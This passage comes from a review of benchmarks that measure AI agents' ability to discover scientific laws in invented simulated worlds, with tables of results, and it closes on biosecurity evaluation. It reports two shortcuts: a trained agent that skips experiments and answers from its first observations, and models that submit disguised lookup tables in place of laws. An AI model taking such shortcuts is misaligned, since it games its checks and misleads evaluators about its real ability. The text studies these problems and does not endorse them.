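4. It repeats this up to five times, stopping early if the improvement is below 0.1% or the error is almost zero.

The researchers also repeated the test with a weaker bank that contained only powers and products of the variables. The choice of bank matters for one population-growth law, whose growth rate combines P with P^(1/3), where P is the population. The weaker bank has no cube root, but the language model proposed P^a, and the program recovered the law by setting a to 1/3. The full bank already contains this term, so the model's proposal would have added nothing.

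The table shows average results over four runs of 129 tasks. A formula counts as accurate if more than 95% of the test points are within 1% of the true value. The last column shows how many formulas have the right form.

| Source of the terms | Accurate to 1% | Nearly exact inside and outside the training range | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bank | 77.7% | 39.5% | 19.8% |
| Language model, real names | 49.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
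| Language model, anonymous symbols | 41.1% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Full bank and model, real names | 77.3% | 39.3% | 18.8% |
| Full bank and model, anonymous symbols | 77.7% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Powers, products and model, real names | 58.1% | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| Powers, products and model, anonymous symbols | 49.8% | 11.8% | 5.0% |

The fixed bank did much better than the language model's terms, and adding those terms to the bank made almost no difference. At the 1% tolerance, the model's terms with real names succeeded in 257 of the 516 runs, and the bank also succeeded in 254 of those 257. The model helped a great deal only when the researchers had weakened the bank, since the full bank already contained most of the useful terms it suggested.

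A program without scientific knowledge can solve some tasks that runs with the bank do not. Yao and colleagues took 30 tasks that an earlier run with the bank had failed and gave them to a more powerful search program, which combines and mutates formulas. Without help from a language model, the program solved between 16 and 21 of them in each of five runs.

Yao and colleagues conclude that a high overall score on LSR-Synth isn't enough to show that a language model contributed scientific knowledge beyond a standard list of terms. They limit their findings to the tasks, banks and budgets they tested, and do not claim that language models are unnecessary for finding equations or that LSR-Synth fails to prevent the memorization of complete formulas. They are also cautious about a smaller experiment on 15 tasks, in which they removed either the type of term that a law needed or the same number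 of irrelevant terms. Removing the needed type lowered accuracy by 10 points more than removing irrelevant terms did, but the margin of error included zero.

This caution is justified, partly because the tests gave the language model a narrow role. It never saw individual data points and couldn't revise its proposals after a failed fit. The researchers also asked it to cover the standard families of terms used in symbolic regression, which is close to asking it to rebuild the bank. They checked their main finding in single runs with four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1, and it changed little. But a frontier model of 2026 might propose terms the bank lacks.

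The results also depend on whether recovering a law means producing an accurate formula or finding the law's form. The bank contains no fractions such as A²/(1 + βA⁴) and no nested functions such as cos(log(A + 1)), both of which appear in the chemistry laws. The search still produced accurate formulas for an average of 33 of the 36 chemistry tasks, so at least some of these formulas were probably good approximations with the wrong form. Across all tasks, the bank led to the right form only about a fifth of the time.

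The language model looks more useful by this measure. Its terms led to the right form in 42 runs, including 26 in which the bank had failed. When the program searched the combined list, it found the right form in none of those 26, because it chose terms by how well they fitted the data and sometimes selected different ones. The combined scores therefore underestimate how many new forms the model supplied. LSR-Synth seems to require little scientific knowledge for accurate prediction, but it is less clear whether the same is true for finding the exact law.

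Yao and colleagues recommend that designers run a fixed bank on new tasks before releasing them. Designers could then label the tasks that the bank solves and keep a separate group of tasks that need rarer terms. The labels would depend on the bank and the search budget, so a larger bank or a longer search might still solve tasks in the separate group.

### Keeping the tasks new

Once a model has trained on an invented law, it can succeed by recalling the law rather than discovering it, however well the law was designed. Any benchmark that publishes its equations runs this risk. Designers can respond by keeping tasks private, generating new ones or drawing on science published after the model's training data ended.

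DiscoverPhysics keeps half of its 22 worlds private. Designers who generate worlds with a program can publish the program and keep only the seeds for the official test secret. But privacy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. For example, the researchers who found two unfair questions in DiscoverPhysics checked only its public worlds. Privacy is also incomplete when researchers test a model through a company's servers, because the company receives the task description.

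New seeds, as in LUCA, replace exposed tasks with fresh ones. But the new worlds come from the same generator, so a model can learn what that generator tends to produce. For example, the eleven terms in LSR-Synth's chemistry laws can form only 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 combinations, however often a designer changes the constants. To keep models from learning the generator's patterns, designers have to change the generator as well as the seed.

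Zhao and colleagues use recent science instead. They select papers whose first preprint and journal publication both came after the tested model's training cutoff. One language model extracts a relation from each paper, and another checks it against the text. The current collection comes from 23 papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. The researchers can rerun the process with later dates when new models appear.

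A newly published relation can still have a familiar form. One of the 24 comes from a theoretical physics paper and gives a normalized entropy y as

y = 12[1 + 0.125(γ − 1)],

where γ is the input that the agent controls. This is the straight line y = 10.5 + 1.5γ, and an agent could find it from two measurements without understanding the physics, although a third would be needed to check that the line is straight. The altered version replaces γ with γ², and the two give the same value at γ = 1.

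Some recent relations may also follow from older theory. Without data, GPT-6 Astra made accurate predictions in 23.6% of its discovery attempts on the new relations, but it never produced the exact formula. On the altered versions, it never succeeded without data. Altering relations from recent sources therefore protects better against recall than using them unchanged.

When GPT-6 Astra ran its own experiments, it found the exact formula for 19.4% of the new relations and 16.7% of their altered versions, compared with 63.3% of the classic relations and 1.7% of their altered versions. Recall of many textbook formulas would explain the much larger gap for the classic relations. But the researchers altered the two collections in different ways, so the 1.7% and 16.7% aren't directly comparable.

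The date filter depends on the training cutoffs that companies report, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule out contamination. Each collection also expires as new models train on later papers. If the researchers replace the relations every year, a change in scores could mean the models have improved or the new relations are easier. They would have to run some older models on the new tasks to tell the difference.

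## What success in an invented world says about real research ability

An agent that finds a hidden law it couldn't have recalled or easily guessed has inferred that law from evidence. But it did so in a simulation, and may not be able to do the same in a laboratory or with real data. There is little direct evidence on this, although a few studies have tested models on real data or in simulators of real systems.

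### The case for the inference

The designers of an invented world know its true law, so they can check whether an agent found it. When an agent fits a new formula to real measurements, there is no known answer to check it against. Because the designers made up the law, the model also can't have learned it from a paper in its training data.

Agents also have to choose experiments, which is part of real research. An agent that raises the substrate concentration to tell whether a simulated enzyme's inhibitor is competitive or noncompetitive is using the same reasoning a biochemist would use with a real enzyme.

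Failure can be informative too. An agent that can't find a law from exact measurements and a complete list of variables would probably struggle without them. But real problems let the agent use what it already knows, so an agent that does badly with altered physics may do well with ordinary physics.

### What the simulations leave out

Prior knowledge is useful to scientists partly because it helps them recognize when to distrust a result. If a student finds that gravity is inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5, the apparatus is probably faulty. In NewtonBench, the same measurement reveals the hidden law, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would check its equipment before claiming a new law of gravity.

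Real variables don't come in a list either, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark which supplies them covers only part of discovery.

Most simulators also leave out broken equipment and ambiguous readings, though designers can add them, as Lorup did in trial versions of Openhagen tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 29 of 32 puzzles in which one or two test results were wrong, and all 16 in which its measuring instrument drifted. But the wrong-result puzzles included the number of wrong results, which a researcher in a real laboratory wouldn't know.

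The same model solved none of 16 long campaigns about hidden number rules, while the scripted solver completed all of them. In the failed campaigns that Lorup read, the model lost earlier results because it hadn't recorded them properly. Keeping good records is part of ordinary research, so an invented world can expose some practical weaknesses even if it misses others.

### Proposing laws for real data

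SciLaws-Real, the companion to SciLaws-Parallel, uses real data from the same 118 research problems. The model gets a fixed dataset and can't run experiments. It proposes a formula, which the scorer tests on data the model hasn't seen.

In one task, the model has to find a formula for how much carbon dioxide a material adsorbs at different pressures. The formula has to work for new groups of measurements, with up to three constants refitted for each group. GPT-5.5 compared four standard adsorption equations and submitted one of them, the Tóth isotherm. It scored 0.53 for fit, slightly above the 0.5 given for matching the best published formula in the benchmark's collection. Knowing which equations to try helped, and beating the published reference didn't require a new law.

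Huang and colleagues score scientific validity separately from fit:

validity = a × M/N

Here N is the number of requirements on the task's scientific checklist and M is the number the formula meets. An LLM judge runs code to check the requirements. The factor a is normally 1, but it is 0 if the submission is a disguised lookup table.

The lookup check is necessary because a program that stores the measurements and returns the nearest one might predict well without expressing any law. The judge looks for large lists of numbers, copied averages and too many adjustable constants. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed this check on 9.3% of tasks, the highest rate of the fourteen models, while GPT-6 failed it on 0.8%.

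Qwen3.7-Max's formula for neutron absorption in gold, with its spurious peak near 47 electronvolts, shows why fit and validity need separate scores. The formula scored 0.73 for fit, the best of any model, but met only two of the five requirements, which would have given it 0.4 for validity. It also failed the lookup check, so its validity score was 0.

A formula can also be valid but inaccurate. Of the eight models that scored 0 for fit on the proton task, seven had perfect validity scores.

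### Model rankings on real and simulated data

The table compares eight of the fourteen models on both parts of the benchmark. Scores are out of 100, with the model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Real data: fit | Real data: validity | Simulator: structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 (1) | 82.9 (1) | 72.5 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 (2) | 81.8 (2) | 58.3 (3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 (3) | 80.8 (5) | 58.7 (2) |
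| Kimi K3 | 47.4 (4) | 78.7 (7) | 47.7 (10) |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.8 (6) | 74.2 (10) | 52.1 (4) |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 (8) | 81.3 (3) | 49.8 (8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 (12) | 80.9 (4) | 48.1 (9) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 (14) | 56.0 (14) | 33.5 (14) |

The same three models lead on real fit and simulated structure, and the same two come last on all three measures. The order of the models in between changes a good deal. Simulator scores therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to large differences between models but a poor guide to small ones.

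Even a large difference in the simulator may not appear on real data. GPT-6's clear lead over GPT-5.5 in the simulator shrank to 1.2 points in fit to real data, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 4.0. The difference in validity was also too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-6 may be better at choosing experiments, which SciLaws-Real doesn't test, or the published formulas may leave little room for improvement.

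The broad agreement is also weak evidence that the simulator measures research skill specifically. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so an ordinary mathematics or coding test might rank these models in a similar order.

Huang and colleagues also found that, on real data, models often tried a better-fitting formula than the one they submitted. The average loss was 0.14 on the fit scale for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose among five of its own finished formulas, 60% of its choices were worse than another candidate on fit or validity and no better on the other measure. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the researchers identified the best formula using test data that the model couldn't see. But scientists can't see the right answer either, so much of their work is judging between their own ideas.

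### Prediction and insight in EurekaBench

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulators of real systems, including a worm's nervous system, an Antarctic ice shelf and the plasma in a fusion reactor. Each of the 26 problems starts with an observation that challenged experts' understanding. The agent has up to four hours to experiment, then submits an explanation, a program that makes predictions, and its notes.

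Two LLM judges check whether the explanation is consistent with the field's basic assumptions. They also answer 306 yes-or-no questions about the insights it supports, such as why ice deforms differently under compression and extension. The table shows four of the seven agents.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions satisfied | Problems with a failed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
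| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

In these averages, the best two agents score slightly below human scientists on predictive accuracy, although according to the paper's abstract agents surpass them. The gap in insight is much larger. More accurate agents weren't reliably more insightful. When two agents differed on both measures for the same problem, the more accurate one had the lower insight score about 40% of the time.

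The insight comparison gives the humans an advantage. Their score comes from existing research on each problem, which had no four-hour limit, and some of the questions come from that same research. An agent that discovered something the experts hadn't thought of would get no credit for it. But experts who reviewed some submissions thought the LLM judges were sometimes too generous to the agents.

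Some of the gap may also reflect what the agents were trying to do. When Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance, insight's contribution to its overall score rose by 32.5 percentage points on a worm problem and 15.8 on a fusion problem. Real scientists don't get such a list, but the result suggests the agent could find some of these insights once it knew what to look for.

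Other failures were more basic. In the fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 identified a simulator setting that might be distorting its results, but never changed the setting to check. A fusion expert rated its work the best of the submissions they had reviewed, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

### Training on invented worlds

If invented worlds exercise a general research skill, practising in them should help a model with other scientific work. Lorup trained a 9-billion-parameter model on Openhagen tasks by repeatedly collecting successful attempts, mostly the model's own, and training on them. The model's success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8% on new tasks from twelve families it had trained on, and from 8.3% to 16.7% on three families left out of training.

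Part of the gain came from better formatting. Before training, 9.0% of the model's attempts across the wider evaluation ended because it failed to give a valid command, compared with 1.6% afterwards. The largest gain was in group testing, where success rose from 32.6% to 80.4%. The original model had ended 59% of those attempts with invalid replies. Success rose by 3.4 points across the other eleven trained families.

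The model improved on two of the three untrained families, both of which closely resemble families it was trained on. It stayed at zero on the third. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it answered 156 of 198 correctly after training, compared with 155 before. That test was meant to detect damage to general reasoning and doesn't involve experiments, so it can't rule out a gain in research skill.

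Training also made the agent more likely to skip experiments in one family of questions, which ask for the joint effect of two causes. Before training, it answered 5 of 23 such questions from the original observations alone. Afterwards, it did so on 19 of 24, while its success rate on the family barely changed. These estimates are occasionally close enough to pass, so training on successful attempts can reinforce the shortcut.

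A second study by Lorup comes closer to testing transfer to real research. The same model practised in simulated laboratories, where it had to analyse an experiment, plan a replication and decide whether a claimed effect was real. Reinforcement learning raised its success in new laboratories of this kind from 22.1% to 72.1%. The effect on other work was much smaller:

| Test | Before training | After training |
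|---|---|---|
| Comparing two measurement methods in a simulated laboratory | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Broader laboratory data analysis | 50.1% | 60.5% |
| Real-data questions | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Workflows based on real cancer-biology replications | 44.7% | 45.4% |

After training, the model scored higher on broader data analysis because it finished more answers in the required format. On the questions it answered both before and after training, its accuracy was almost unchanged, at 64.5% and 64.2%.

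Seven real-data questions are too few to show that training did harm, and the 38 workflows come from only three experiments. An earlier checkpoint scored 58.6% on the workflows, so the result also depends on when training stops. Lorup has set aside a test on real-data workflows but hasn't yet looked at the results. So far, there is good evidence that practice helps with similar simulated tasks, but little evidence that it improves judgement on real data.

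### Implications for hazardous capabilities

A high score in an invented world would give evaluators evidence that a model can work out unpublished steps, which a knowledge test can't provide. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, four of them published, and a model completes each published step 90% of the time. If it can work out the unpublished step 10% of the time, it completes the whole project in about 7% of attempts (0.9⁴ × 0.1). If it can do so 50% of the time, it completes the project in about 33%. The model could get the same score on a knowledge test in both cases.

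If all five steps are published, the model succeeds 59% of the time without discovering anything. A low discovery score is therefore not evidence of safety when published methods are enough to cause harm. The model may also score higher with a larger budget or a better harness, such as EvoSCM.

The distinction between known and new methods seems to matter in biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on laboratory-related tasks relevant to biosecurity. The models did very well on tasks with published protocols and less well on a task without one, though those that attempted it still outscored the median human expert. Three models refused that task, which doesn't show that they lack the ability.

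Invented worlds are practical for this kind of testing because their content is harmless. Designers can share the tasks without spreading dangerous information, and models have little reason to refuse them. But Liu and colleagues also recommend that tasks match steps in a plausible route to harm, and tasks about an imaginary organism or force law don't. A high score would be a reason to run more specific tests under secure conditions, but not an estimate of the danger.

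Liu and colleagues report that major AI companies use ABC-Bench and cite its tasks in model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. Neither Lorup nor Huang and colleagues report such use of their invented worlds, though developers or government institutes may run similar tests that the benchmark papers don't mention. An assessor who used an invented world would still need to test knowledge and practical skill separately, because a model can be dangerous without being good at discovery.
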